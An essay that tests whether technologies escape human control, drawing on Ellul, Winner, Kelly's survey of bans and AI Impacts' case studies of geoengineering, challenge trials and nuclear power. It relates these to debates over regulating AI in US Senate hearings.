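# Have technologies escaped human control? Nuclear power, GM crops, CFCs and supersonic flight as tests, and what they imply for AI

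## What it means for a technology to be out of control

The autonomous technology thesis is the claim that technology develops by a logic of its own, and that people adapt to it more than they direct it. The idea is about two centuries old. In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) found versions of it in Thomas Carlyle, Ralph Waldo Emerson and Henry Adams, and later in scientists and philosophers. The physicist Werner Heisenberg thought that technical civilisation had gone far beyond human control, and the philosopher Martin Heidegger wrote that its advance could never be stopped. Sceptics can point to technologies that societies slowed, refused, replaced or confined, such as nuclear power, genetically modified crops in Europe, the refrigerant gases called CFCs, and supersonic flight over land. Whether these examples refute the thesis depends on what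 "out of control" means, and people have used the phrase in several ways.

The most uncompromising modern version comes from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. His *La Technique* came out in 1954 and the English translation, *The Technological Society*, in 1964, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. Ellul used "technique" to mean every method, in any field of activity, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that has "absolute efficiency" for its time, which includes office routines as well as engines. He argued that technique has become autonomous: each advance supplies the parts for later ones, and inventors do little more than fit the parts together. He concluded, "There can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy." He told his American readers that this would happen unless people pulled themselves together and asserted themselves.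 Ellul (1980), in *The Technological System*, went further and declared the stage of the "technological society" over because technology had become a system.

Winner treats the same idea as a symptom to be diagnosed. He uses "autonomous technology" as a label for every view on which technology has somehow escaped human agency. He calls the notion, at least on the surface, "patently bizarre", and is puzzled that so many level-headed people have held it. Autonomy is a political and moral word. An autonomous being governs itself, and Kant used the term for a will that follows moral laws of its own making. We would expect human will to govern technology from outside, so calling technology autonomous also implies that human will is weak. Winner gives no single verdict on whether technology is out of control. He sorts through the complaints under the label, some of which seem to him more substantial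 than others.

To complain that a technology is out of control is to assume that people should be able to control it. In the ordinary view, people understand what they have made, control it firmly, and can choose to use it well or badly. Winner sets a modern grievance against each of these beliefs: individuals understand very little of the machinery and organisation they depend on, large systems grow or misbehave against the wishes of the people who run them, and the choice of a tool already favours some ends over others. In practice, one of these problems can occur without the others. Someone who has no idea how a refinery works may live in a town that voted to close it. Nearly everyone is ignorant in this way, and that ignorance is poor evidence of whether a society can stop or redirect a technology.

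In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes at length, the historian Leo Marx objects to making "technology" the subject of active verbs. His example is the common statement that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern farming and set off the migration of black farm workers to northern cities. He argues that such sentences divert attention from the economic and political relations among people that caused the upheaval, and that they feed the public's sense of impotence. He is right about the grammar, and any case history should name who decided. But his objection does not refute Ellul's claim, which is about results that no one chose. Thousands of farm owners can produce such a result when each makes a sensible purchase.

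Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary examines a video lecture that the US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. Sanders wants a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the wealthy in answer to AI, yet on Zachary's reading he describes AI as a force that acts on society from outside. Zachary finds much the same view in virtually every influential American who speaks about AI. Academic specialists, by contrast, mostly think that society shapes its technologies. Some 25 years ago, in an essay that Zachary quotes, Winner observed that people outside the scholarly world were convinced they must scramble to catch up with developments beyond anyone's deliberation. This conviction can matter even if it is false, because officials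 who think a development is unstoppable have little reason to try to stop it.

### Three claims under one name

The inevitability claim is that any technology that can be built and would be profitable will be built and used somewhere. A single counterexample would disprove it, but that would have to be a technology that engineers could build, that somebody stood to profit from, and that nobody anywhere uses. This is a demanding standard, because a ban in one country is not a counterexample if other countries keep using the technology.

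Someone who believes that every profitable technology eventually gets built can explain away any counterexample in two ways. The first is to say that the technology must not have been profitable, or someone would have built it. Evidence of profitability therefore has to come from something other than the outcome, such as orders, investment, or sales in places without a ban. The second is to say that the technology will still be built one day. No observation can refute a prediction without a date, so the fair question is how long people have held out while the incentive persisted. Many who talk of inevitability would probably accept the weaker claim that most profitable technologies get built, which a single exception does not refute. Testing that claim would require counting refusals and adoptions, and the count would be biased towards adoptions because rejected technologies leave behind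 fewer firms and records and interest fewer historians.

The no-steering claim is that people cannot choose the form a technology takes or how they use it. Someone could accept this and still reject inevitability, believing that a society can refuse a technology but cannot shape one it accepts. A decision that changed a technology's design or uses in the direction the deciders intended would be evidence against the claim. A rule that only required what manufacturers were about to do anyway would not.

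Winner illustrates change that no one steers with Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolts, a reindeer-herding people in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland, who replaced dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles in the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought in the first one for fishing trips. Herders saw that snowmobiles let them do the annual round-up in a single operation, and they gave up the winter herding that had kept the reindeer close and tame. The animals returned to the wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised round-ups strained pregnant females. Many families, squeezed by the cost of buying and running the machines, sold their stock and left herding, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became hierarchical.

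The Skolts chose the snowmobile but not the changes that followed. Their story is evidence that people did not steer the technology, not that they could not have done so. Winner thinks that many so-called unintended consequences, such as the rising noise level of cities, were easy to foresee and limit, but that the plans behind them seldom included any effort to prevent them. He suggests calling this "technological drift" rather than determinism. Technology can drift even when people are able to control it, if they don't use that ability. A case of successful steering would therefore count against the claim that people cannot steer technology, but not against Winner's diagnosis.

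Ellul himself held the system claim, that single technologies may be stopped but the technical system as a whole grows under nobody's direction. He thought the "ensemble", his word for all techniques together, could progress without limit. Winner warns that critics often refute Ellul on points he never made. For instance, Ellul does not deny that a government can fund one line of research and neglect another, but he thinks such choices insignificant compared with the whole. One refused technology would disprove the universal inevitability claim, but even ten would not disprove the system claim.

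Evidence against the system claim would have to be a deliberate decision, or a long run of them, that lastingly changed the pace or direction of technical development in general. Even then, Ellul could reply that when chemists replace a harmful substance with a safer one, they add laboratories, test procedures and inspectors, so technique has still grown. If every refusal that works through a substitute counts as growth, it is hard to say what would not, and a claim that fits every outcome is weak support for fatalism about any particular one. A more modest claim, that nobody directs technical development as a whole, is very likely true, but it is compatible with control over parts of it, just as publishers enforce spelling although nobody directs the English language. For someone worried about one dangerous technology, the system claim matters less than whether people can refuse or reshape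 that technology.

### Refusal, restriction, steering and delay

A refusal is a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that engineers can already make and that someone wants. A restriction is a rule that permits a technology only in some places, forms or uses. Steering means changing what a technology becomes, as when a government forces manufacturers to find a substitute or sets a standard that the product must meet. A delay is a temporary halt, after which people take up the technology.

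Whether a ban counts as a refusal, a restriction or a delay can depend on the scale and the date at which it is judged. A country that bans a crop has refused it, but worldwide the same ban is a restriction, because farmers elsewhere still plant the crop. A ban still in force might later be lifted, so it can only be called a refusal so far.

Firms often abandon products because customers stay away or a rival is cheaper, and this doesn't show that a society can turn down something it wants. The distinction is harder to draw when worry about harm raises a product's price. If a regulator, under public pressure, requires extra safety equipment, costs may rise until buyers lose interest, and the product will appear in the accounts as unprofitable. Classifying such a case means judging whether the product would have been profitable without the requirement, and that judgement can rarely be more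 than probable.

### Five tests

Five questions, the same for every case, help to keep these things apart:

- Incentive: was there something worth pursuing? If nobody stood to gain money, power or convenience, non-use needs no further explanation.
- Deliberateness: did a decision about harm stop the technology, or did it fade for other reasons?
- Extent: where did the decision hold? One region, most of the rich world, and the whole planet are very different answers for the inevitability claim.
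- Duration: how long did it last, and did the incentive persist in the meantime?
- Aftermath: what replaced the technology, and with what side effects?

Long non-use of a technology is weak evidence of control unless some people wanted to use it and others refused. Steam power in the ancient world is an example. Hero of Alexandria developed primitive versions of the basic elements of the railway, a steam engine and a wheeled cart that moved on wooden rails. According to Winner, the engine never became more than an interesting toy, and the cart was used only in the theatre, where it carried a god on stage by hand power. This case fails the tests of incentive and deliberateness, though it would be one of the most successful refusals on record if judged by extent and duration alone. The historian E. J. Dijksterhuis thought the availability of slaves reduced the need for machines, and Benjamin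 Farrington blamed the ancients' habit of separating science from practical work. Neither explanation involves anyone deciding that steam was dangerous. Industry did adopt steam engines later, when they had buyers.

Nineteenth-century China, which Winner mentions in passing, scores better. People there actively opposed the introduction of modern technology while industrial states were visibly gaining wealth and military strength from it, so they refused despite an incentive to adopt it. How far the case passes the test of deliberateness depends on motive, because a ruling group protecting its own position is not quite the same as a society weighing a harm. The refusal was limited to one country, so it does not weaken the inevitability claim. Winner says opposition of this kind gave way only when a colonial power broke it or an upheaval at home put supporters of the new technology in charge,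 so judged by its aftermath, the refusal was a delay.

Each of the four modern cases is hard to judge on a different test. Nuclear power stalled in several countries where it had once grown quickly, but it is disputed whether the halt was deliberate, because public opposition and construction costs could each explain it. Farmers in much of the Americas planted genetically modified crops while most European farmers did not, so the issue is how widely the technology was refused. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and industry switched to other chemicals, so whether this counts as refusing a technology or steering it depends on what happened afterward. Several governments barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise of the sonic boom, and the open question is how long such restrictions last.

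## The view that technologies cannot be stopped

People who think that nobody can stop a technology usually argue that people choose whichever method does a job better, and that a country that holds out falls behind or has to conform to a standard that everyone else has settled on. They also argue that persuading one inventor to give up achieves little, because others are working on the same problem. Governments can pass bans, on this view, but bans lapse, and the offices that governments create to manage technology mostly help to produce more of it. There is decent evidence for each of these steps, though some of it supports a weaker claim than the one people draw from it.

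### Efficiency as the judge

In *The Technological Society*, under the heading "Automatism of Technical Choice", Ellul argued that the choice between technical methods is automatic, and he took the idea up again in *The Technological System*. He compares choosing between two methods to judging whether three or four is bigger. Once engineers have measured the results, nothing is left to decide, and a machine could choose as well as a person. He thinks that people still go through the process of choosing, but that a technical society has taught them to want technical growth, so they could not have chosen otherwise.

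Ellul accepts that governments can make mistakes at the start, because a new technology usually arrives in several versions and they may back the wrong one. On his account, the United States chose enriched uranium for its nuclear reactors, while France and Britain chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for a bomb. After a lot of testing and spending, the French and British had to accept that only enriched uranium was usable for generating electricity. Something similar happened with French television. In 1947 France alone adopted a picture of 819 lines, but it later had to switch to the common standard of 625 lines to move to colour, and viewers with old sets had to accept the change.

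The French electricity and television cases are good examples of how a country that goes its own way is pushed to conform. But the French always wanted electricity and television, and gave up only a particular way of getting them. Neither case shows what happens to a country that would rather do without a technology. Ellul merely asserts that such a country would have to conform too, since he holds that the choice is never whether to use a technology, only which version to use.

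What counts as efficient also depends on what people choose to measure. Ellul complains that road builders fell huge numbers of trees beside highways, although trees matter more and more for people's health, and that speed wins without any deliberation. Speed wins if road builders measure speed. If the law made them count the lost trees against a road, the same calculation could give a different result. Ellul would answer that every such obstacle eventually gives way to what is technically possible. We can check this historical claim against cases.

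### Control as more technique

Ellul's second argument is that attempts to direct technical growth are part of that growth. His examples are two bodies, one private and one public, that the French set up in the 1960s to search universities and laboratories for new ideas and carry them into industry. He thinks the technical system produced these bodies because it needed institutions to speed it up, although they look like intervention from outside. In his view, forecasting doesn't steer technology either. Forecasters warn people what is coming so that they can adjust before the conflict between society and technology becomes insoluble. He doesn't believe that even full planning, in which a government would deliberately combine technology and the economy, would end the phase in which technology augments itself. In principle it would, but he thinks the drive behind the system would remain outside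 the plan.

Unsurprisingly, agencies meant to speed up innovation did not slow it down. An agency set up to ban a chemical also counts as technique in Ellul's sense, but its ban may still remove the chemical from the shops.

### The American supersonic airliner

Ellul knew the obvious counterexample, the American supersonic passenger aircraft. President Kennedy committed the US government to building it in 1963, and Congress ended the project in 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on development and design. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, the project survived technical setbacks and unfavourable official reviews under three presidents before widespread public opposition halted it.

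Ellul's comments on the American supersonic airliner are brief and hard to reconcile. In one passage he endorses the statement, "without exception", that people never forgo a technical device once it is available. A few lines later he says that they very rarely renounce one, and grants that the American airliner "was certainly the case". Elsewhere he lists a long-range American supersonic aircraft with variable geometry, apparently the same project, alongside natural-uranium reactors as options that people tried and dropped on the way to the right one. If Americans renounced the airliner, his law has at least one exception, whereas dropping a technical dead end would not count as renouncing it.

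Ellul also has a general reply to cases of this sort. He says people give up a method that is excellent from one standpoint only because they have looked more closely and found it "less efficient on other scores". Companies that had concentrated production in giant factories later spread it out again, and some gave up record output per worker for steadier output. Those firms were still pursuing efficiency. But if the "other scores" include noise over people's houses or voters' anger at the expense, then a public that refuses an aircraft because of the noise has weighed a harm and said no, which is what believers in control say people can do. If Ellul calls this a judgement of efficiency too, he and his critics differ only over a word, and the law that whatever can be done must be done no longer rules out any outcome.

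### Someone else will invent it

There is better evidence that stopping one inventor achieves little. Kevin Kelly, a founder of the magazine *Wired*, collects much of it in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876. Three historians of Edison's light bulb list 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs. During the Second World War, six teams of physicists, cut off from one another by secrecy, each worked out the formula for the critical mass of a nuclear chain reaction. Kelly also reports that Adam Jaffe of Brandeis University studied patent disputes and found that in 45 percent of them both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 percent within a year.

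Ellul's explanation is that engineers in advanced countries have the same equipment and face the same problems, so they arrive at the same results within months of each other. He therefore thinks industrial espionage matters little. He limits the claim to countries with enough equipment and wealth and a "technological passion". If that passion is a condition, a country without it might behave differently, so the argument depends on every advanced country continuing to have it.

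Kelly thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable but Edison's version of it wasn't, and he says the same of the microphone and the laser. His account of the physicists leaves more room for human choice than he seems to notice. Of the six teams that discovered the formula, four treated it as theory and did little with it, two used it in experiments, and only one built a bomb during the war. The teams' paths differed partly because of what their governments and leaders decided to do.

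One of Kelly's statistical arguments also supports his view only in part. The psychologist Dean Simonton gathered 1,546 cases of invention and counted how many had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce, and Kelly infers that inventors are close to interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also includes cases with no discoverer at all. If an average of μ people hit on each possible discovery in a given period, the share that everybody misses is e<sup>−μ</sup>, which is 37 percent for an average of one person and 5 percent for an average of three. Historians can't list inventions that nobody made, so their counts leave these cases out. Someone may still make the missed discoveries later, but the model doesn't support the idea that every possible invention appears on schedule.

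### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed the most precise version of the view. According to *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, he hypothesizes that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, as long as efforts to develop science and technology continue.

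The conjecture applies only if technological development in general continues, so it makes no prediction if a catastrophe, or a lasting worldwide decision, effectively ends research. If people closed one field and carried on with the rest, it would still apply, and a supporter would expect someone to reach the forbidden capability eventually through a neighbouring field. Ellul similarly thought that when one branch stalls, progress in others, sometimes apparently unrelated ones, lets people get round the obstacle.

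A worldwide ban with a constant chance of failing will eventually fail. If there is a 10 percent chance in every century that someone breaks it, the chance that it survives ten centuries is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent, and after fifty centuries it is about half a percent. But if the chance of a breach starts at 10 percent and halves every century, because monitoring improves or people lose interest, the ban has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. The argument that technologies cannot be stopped therefore depends on whether the chance of a breach shrinks fast enough, and nobody has good data on that over such periods.

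The conjecture is also only about capabilities, whereas the inevitability claim requires that people build and use the technologies. Engineers know how to build many things that nobody uses, and a society that learned to make a weapon but never made one would be consistent with everything Bostrom says. The conjecture also doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive. In *The Future of Humanity*, the chapter that EA Forum cites for the conjecture, Bostrom defends long-range prediction against writers who think we can prepare for the future without it. But a prediction that people will eventually have a technology is of limited use to someone deciding whether to restrict it this decade. A person could accept the conjecture and still care a great deal about which capabilities come first.

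### Kelly's survey of bans

Kelly has the most direct evidence that bans fail, because he tried to find every one. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, a post on his website, he reports finding about 40 large-scale prohibitions of a technology in the last 1,000 years. He counted only official injunctions against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. The longest he lists are bans on guns in Shogun Japan (one century), silk reeling in Italy (two centuries) and ocean-going exploration ships in Ming China (three centuries). He plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and found that later bans were shorter. He attributes this to the faster turnover of products, and concludes that a ban can only postpone a technology.

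His chart is seriously flawed because it includes only prohibitions that had ended, a limit he states without drawing the consequence. On a chart drawn in 2010, a ban from 2000 could appear only if it had lasted ten years or less, while a ban from 1700 could appear with any length up to 310 years. Recent bans therefore have to look short, even if governments keep them in force as long as they ever did.

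A small invented example makes this plain. Suppose that governments introduce four bans in each of the years 1700, 1900, 1960 and 2000, and that every time the four last 5, 25, 60 and 190 years. The true average is 70 years throughout. Someone who draws Kelly's chart in 2010 gets this:

| Bans begin | Ended by 2010 (length in years) | Still in force in 2010 | Average length on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
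| 1700 | 5, 25, 60, 190 | none | 70 |
| 1900 | 5, 25, 60 | one | 30 |
| 1960 | 5, 25 | two | 15 |
| 2000 | 5 | three | 5 |

The averages fall from 70 years to 5, and nothing about the bans has changed.

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They call those cases censored and include them in the calculation for as long as they were observed, usually with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. In the example, all 16 bans are under observation at five years and four end then, so three quarters survive. The bans from 2000 drop out of the calculation after ten years. Of the nine bans still under observation at 25 years, three end, so two thirds of those survive and the estimate falls to two thirds of three quarters, or one half. The 1960 bans drop out at 50 years. Two of the four bans still under observation at 60 years end then, which lowers the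 estimate to one quarter. The researcher gets the correct proportions without waiting for the remaining bans to end.

Kelly could redo his survey in this way. He may have drawn the chart before 2010, since its file name on his blog, The Technium, reads like a date in February 2006. The exact cut-off doesn't matter, because the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land was in force in both years and he couldn't include it. None of this proves that bans are lasting longer, or that his trend is false. Products turn over faster than they did in the Middle Ages, and a ban on one of them may well lapse sooner. Readers can't tell from his chart whether the shortening is real or comes from how the bans were selected, and it is probably some of each.

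Two of Kelly's other inferences are shaky. He treats the small number of bans as a sign that banning a technology is hard, but the number would also be small if governments had rarely tried to ban anything. One would have to compare the 40 bans with the number of serious attempts. He also says that bans don't last much longer than the normal life of an accepted technology. But a ban that lasts until a machine is obsolete everywhere has kept it out for as long as it was useful. Kelly would call this a postponement because an improved successor then arrives. It might equally be a success, depending on whether the successor does the same harm.

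His point about geography is much stronger than his chart. He writes that a technology banned in one country will thrive in another and later return to the first. This argument doesn't depend on how long the average ban lasts, so correcting the chart would not answer it.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The durations are uncertain even for Kelly's best-known case, the Japanese restrictions on guns. Kelly says they lasted a century. The historian David E. Nye, who reviewed *What Technology Wants* in American Scientist (2011), says the Japanese took up the gun briefly and then gave it up for "several centuries". He cites this against Kelly as an example of backsliding that a theory of inevitable progress can't explain. Other accounts give 250 years, which is about the length of Tokugawa rule (1603 to 1868). With only 40 cases, few of them long, a difference of 150 years in one would visibly move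 a point on the chart.

Part of the disagreement is over what happened. "Ban" is probably the wrong word for how Tokugawa Japan treated guns. Historians of the period tend to describe a system of controls, in which the shogunate supervised gunsmiths and limited who could own and carry guns, while lords kept guns in their armouries and farmers used them against wild boar and deer. How long the restriction lasted depends on whether a writer dates it by the strictest rules or by how little the Japanese developed their guns. The episode is also a poor test of whether a society can renounce a weapon that it needs. The Tokugawa had won the civil wars and had few battles left to fight, so the incentive to make better guns was weak. That incentive returned in the 1850s, when Western warships arrived, and the Japanese rearmed quickly. Kelly can reasonably call the episode a postponement, though it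 lasted 250 years.

### What the belief does to lawmakers

Nye calls the belief in inevitability dangerous because it makes regulation seem pointless, and he adds that it can make people fear technology. Winner observed in the 1970s that people took the disruptions of technical change to be inevitable simply because nobody asked whether there were alternatives. The belief may help to make itself true. Kelly remarks that every inventor he has known rushes to release an idea before somebody else does. If everyone working on an invention thinks this way, they will produce it quickly, so each will have been right to hurry.

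Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looked for such effects in six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted their statements, and the senators', into recurring themes, one of which was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, a senior vice president of the chip maker Nvidia, told the subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the published algorithms and send software anywhere in the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, didn't explicitly call AI inevitable, but Leach reads him as treating only the manner and timing of its release as a choice. He contrasted giving institutions time to adapt with building a very powerful system in secret and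 releasing it all at once.

Leach argues that this way of talking discourages regulation. Her main example is the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who said of the experts' call for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. She thinks he concluded this because he assumed the technology was unstoppable. She adds that this assumption makes a legislator's job easier, because legislators need not devise a remedy for something nobody can prevent.

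The quotations are evidence that the idea was present, but weaker evidence of its influence. Leach works from representative statements, so it is hard to tell how common the view was, and two of the witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause. Blumenthal's remark also has a simpler reading. He was describing companies racing for profit under few rules, and a person can doubt that a pause will happen without thinking that technology has a logic of its own. Leach's case would be stronger if she could show that a senator dropped a proposal because of this view.

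Leach also accuses the industry of contradicting itself, because its representatives describe AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that strict rules would stall it. The two claims are compatible if they are about different countries. Someone who warns senators to protect the American lead, as Dally did, can believe that other countries will build AI whatever Congress does and that Congress could still drive the work abroad. But then national rules do have an effect, and the case against them depends on how other governments would respond.

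## The view that societies often refuse or redirect technologies

Kelly looked for bans and found few that lasted. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, looks more broadly at what people don't make. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an essay for people who fear advanced AI but think nobody could slow it, she writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Most of what engineers could build is worthless, so she focuses on technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, but that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because they worried about safety or ethics.

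Grace's list runs from nuclear energy and fracking to recreational drugs. She reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The biologists who first learned to combine DNA from different organisms organised a moratorium on their own work, then agreed on guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Grace thinks it is common to slow a technology out of caution, even excessive caution. She also suspects that people who call restraint hopeless treat every incentive as irresistible and dismiss any delay that isn't permanent.

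Grace partly answers Kelly's best argument, that a technology banned in one country will thrive in another. She says that countries with quite different cultures have often settled on similar caution without a treaty. Her clearest example is the cloning and genetic modification of human beings, which hardly any country pursues although it might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a researcher who edited the genes of babies. Grace thinks that this sort of coordination can come from shared fears or from the wish not to be shunned, which can keep people from wearing Victorian dress even if they find it beautiful. Human genetic modification may be an easy case, though. A government that edited embryos in the hope of a more capable workforce would wait about twenty years for the first workers, so a weak temptation, rather than a strong norm, could explain why countries agree.

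Grace also argues that economic forces are weaker than people suppose, because small obstacles can hold up valuable things that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness had been killing around 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin is good evidence against the idea that people promptly build whatever would be profitable, but it also makes the rest of her list harder to interpret. If a life-saving drug could go undeveloped for eleven years with nobody against it, a technology that some people do oppose might have gone undeveloped even without their opposition. Grace acknowledges that the list is rough, and remarks that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may be on it only because they "just aren't useful".

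### Resisted temptations

Grace's colleagues have tried to support the idea with case studies. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which someone might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm that would not fall directly on them. This definition combines the tests of incentive and deliberateness, and it is narrower than refusal. It excludes a government that gives up a weapon for fear of retaliation, because that government is protecting itself.

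AI Impacts researchers find candidate cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching what others have written, then investigate a promising one. By October 2023, their *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases, all researched by Jeffrey Heninger: geoengineering, vaccine challenge trials and nuclear power. It listed eleven more, including CFCs, genetically modified crops and airships, as plausible but not investigated.

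### Geoengineering

Heninger studied a form of geoengineering called stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spray fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight, as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), he estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, mostly from avoided climate damage. Side effects such as lower solar power output would cost about $100 billion a year or less.

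No one able to act would receive more than a small fraction of that benefit. Heninger estimates that a large country might have a net gain of about $10 billion a year, which is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global gain. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. An oil company might want to save its market, but it would risk a backlash, and he thinks its gain would be marginal. He considers large countries the most likely to try, and asks why none has.

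His answer is that they won't act without outdoor experiments, which scientists and campaigners have prevented. Climate scientists long treated geoengineering as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing a year. Two teams had tried to run outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither was able to. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and public funders tended to follow their lead. Environmental groups, sometimes together with indigenous groups, lobbied governments to stop particular projects.

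The block on research has weakened since March 2023. According to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, funders had spent about $340 million on the field by the end of 2025, and commercial and philanthropic backers put in more than $60 million that year. Some outdoor projects have gone ahead, while opposition or conflicts of interest ended others. ARIA, a research funder that the British government sponsors, is to support five small outdoor experiments, although the government says it has no plans to deploy the technology. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes strong resistance to experiments that the public can see, while similar work advances in less visible settings. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on intervening in the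 climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) contrasts the meeting with an agreement a few years earlier in which hundreds of researchers called for an end to public funding of the research.

Solar geoengineering still faces active opposition. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes a decision under the UN biodiversity convention as a de facto moratorium on outdoor activities, and the Parliament wants an EU-wide moratorium on use. Mathur (2026) reports in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* that nobody has deployed the technology on a scale that could cool the planet. The best-known private effort, by the American start-up Make Sunsets, had released about a tenth of a tonne of sulphur dioxide from balloons.

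Sunlight reflection is one of the best cases for the view that people can refuse a technology, because nobody uses it at scale. It is much less clear that countries have had a strong incentive to use it. Rick Korzekwa, another researcher at AI Impacts, is not surprised that no country has deployed it. It would work within months or a few years, and the damage from warming is not yet very great, so a country loses little by waiting. Even a government with no scruples might well have waited. The shortage of research is better evidence of restraint, because the case for waiting doesn't explain it, but that restraint is now weakening. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that six decades after the first papers nobody can say whether people could ever use the method responsibly. Her organisation, Reflective, is promoting a programme of 45 research activities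 to find out, so she has an interest in the question staying open, but Heninger's account supports her on the state of knowledge. If the new experiments lead to use, the taboo will only have delayed the technology.

### Challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, so they need fewer people and less time. Heninger's *vaccine challenge trials* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes challenge trials as a temptation that people have only partly resisted, because researchers have run them for dozens of diseases, including malaria and cholera. Heninger traces the caution to ethics committees called institutional review boards, which the US Congress set up in 1974 after scandals such as the one at the Willowbrook School, where researchers used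 mentally disabled children in hepatitis trials. People blame boards for approving disastrous studies but rarely thank them for approving useful ones, so boards have good reason to hesitate.

Heninger's largest estimate of forgone value concerns Covid-19. Pfizer's and Moderna's final-stage vaccine trials began in July 2020 and took four months. A challenge trial could have taken two, so he counts two months saved. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion in total, including 1.1 million to 1.4 million deaths. Heninger spreads this evenly over 25 months, which gives $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 deaths for two months. For a worldwide estimate, he multiplies the dollar figures by four and the deaths by six.

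This method assumes that a vaccine two months earlier would have removed two average months of the pandemic. Heninger also makes an estimate from the change in annual deaths. Covid-19 killed 540,000 Americans in the year before vaccines became common and 430,000 in the year after, a difference of roughly 10,000 a month, so having vaccines two months earlier would have saved about 20,000 lives, around a fifth of his other figure. He considers both estimates too low, partly because the worst of the American pandemic came just before vaccines were widely available.

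The two-month estimate is itself doubtful. Before a challenge trial can start, researchers have to produce the virus to a medical standard and find a dose that makes volunteers only mildly ill. Heninger says this normally takes at least 12 to 18 months, and eight at best. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so even with eight months of preparation, a two-month trial would have finished in November, at about the same time as the ordinary trials. His estimate requires researchers to have been ready by July. He also considers skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers to someone already ill, which might have saved six months, but he calls this very speculative. Slow approvals probably account for some of the preparation time, so the boards may still deserve part of the blame. *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues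 that the trials might not have sped up vaccines and would have violated several principles of medical ethics.

The risk to volunteers in past challenge trials was small. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites a count of more than 15,000 participants between 1980 and 2023 that found no deaths and 24 serious adverse events, none of which led to more than a brief hospital stay. It adds that it is unclear how American regulators would use challenge trial results in deciding whether to approve a vaccine, which makes the trials' commercial value hard to judge. A company that avoided them may simply have doubted that they would be profitable.

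### Who could have captured the value

Heninger thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by selling a vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa is less sure. He says in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that demand for the vaccines was not changing quickly, so the companies might not have gained much by selling them sooner. The US government had also ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance.

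Korzekwa applies the same doubt to all three cases. Society would have gained hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but he cannot tell whether the incentive for those who could have acted was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases demonstrate strong resistance. The problem is serious because when everybody shares the benefits of something, too few people will pay for it, whether or not anyone objects on ethical grounds. Many cities lack clean air for this reason, even though they never refused it.

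He accepts that there was some incentive, since governments spend heavily on public health for its own sake and drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials. He also thinks that social norms helped hold these technologies back. A company that infected volunteers in defiance of the FDA would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps gone out of business, and an oil executive who paid to dim the sun would look like a villain.

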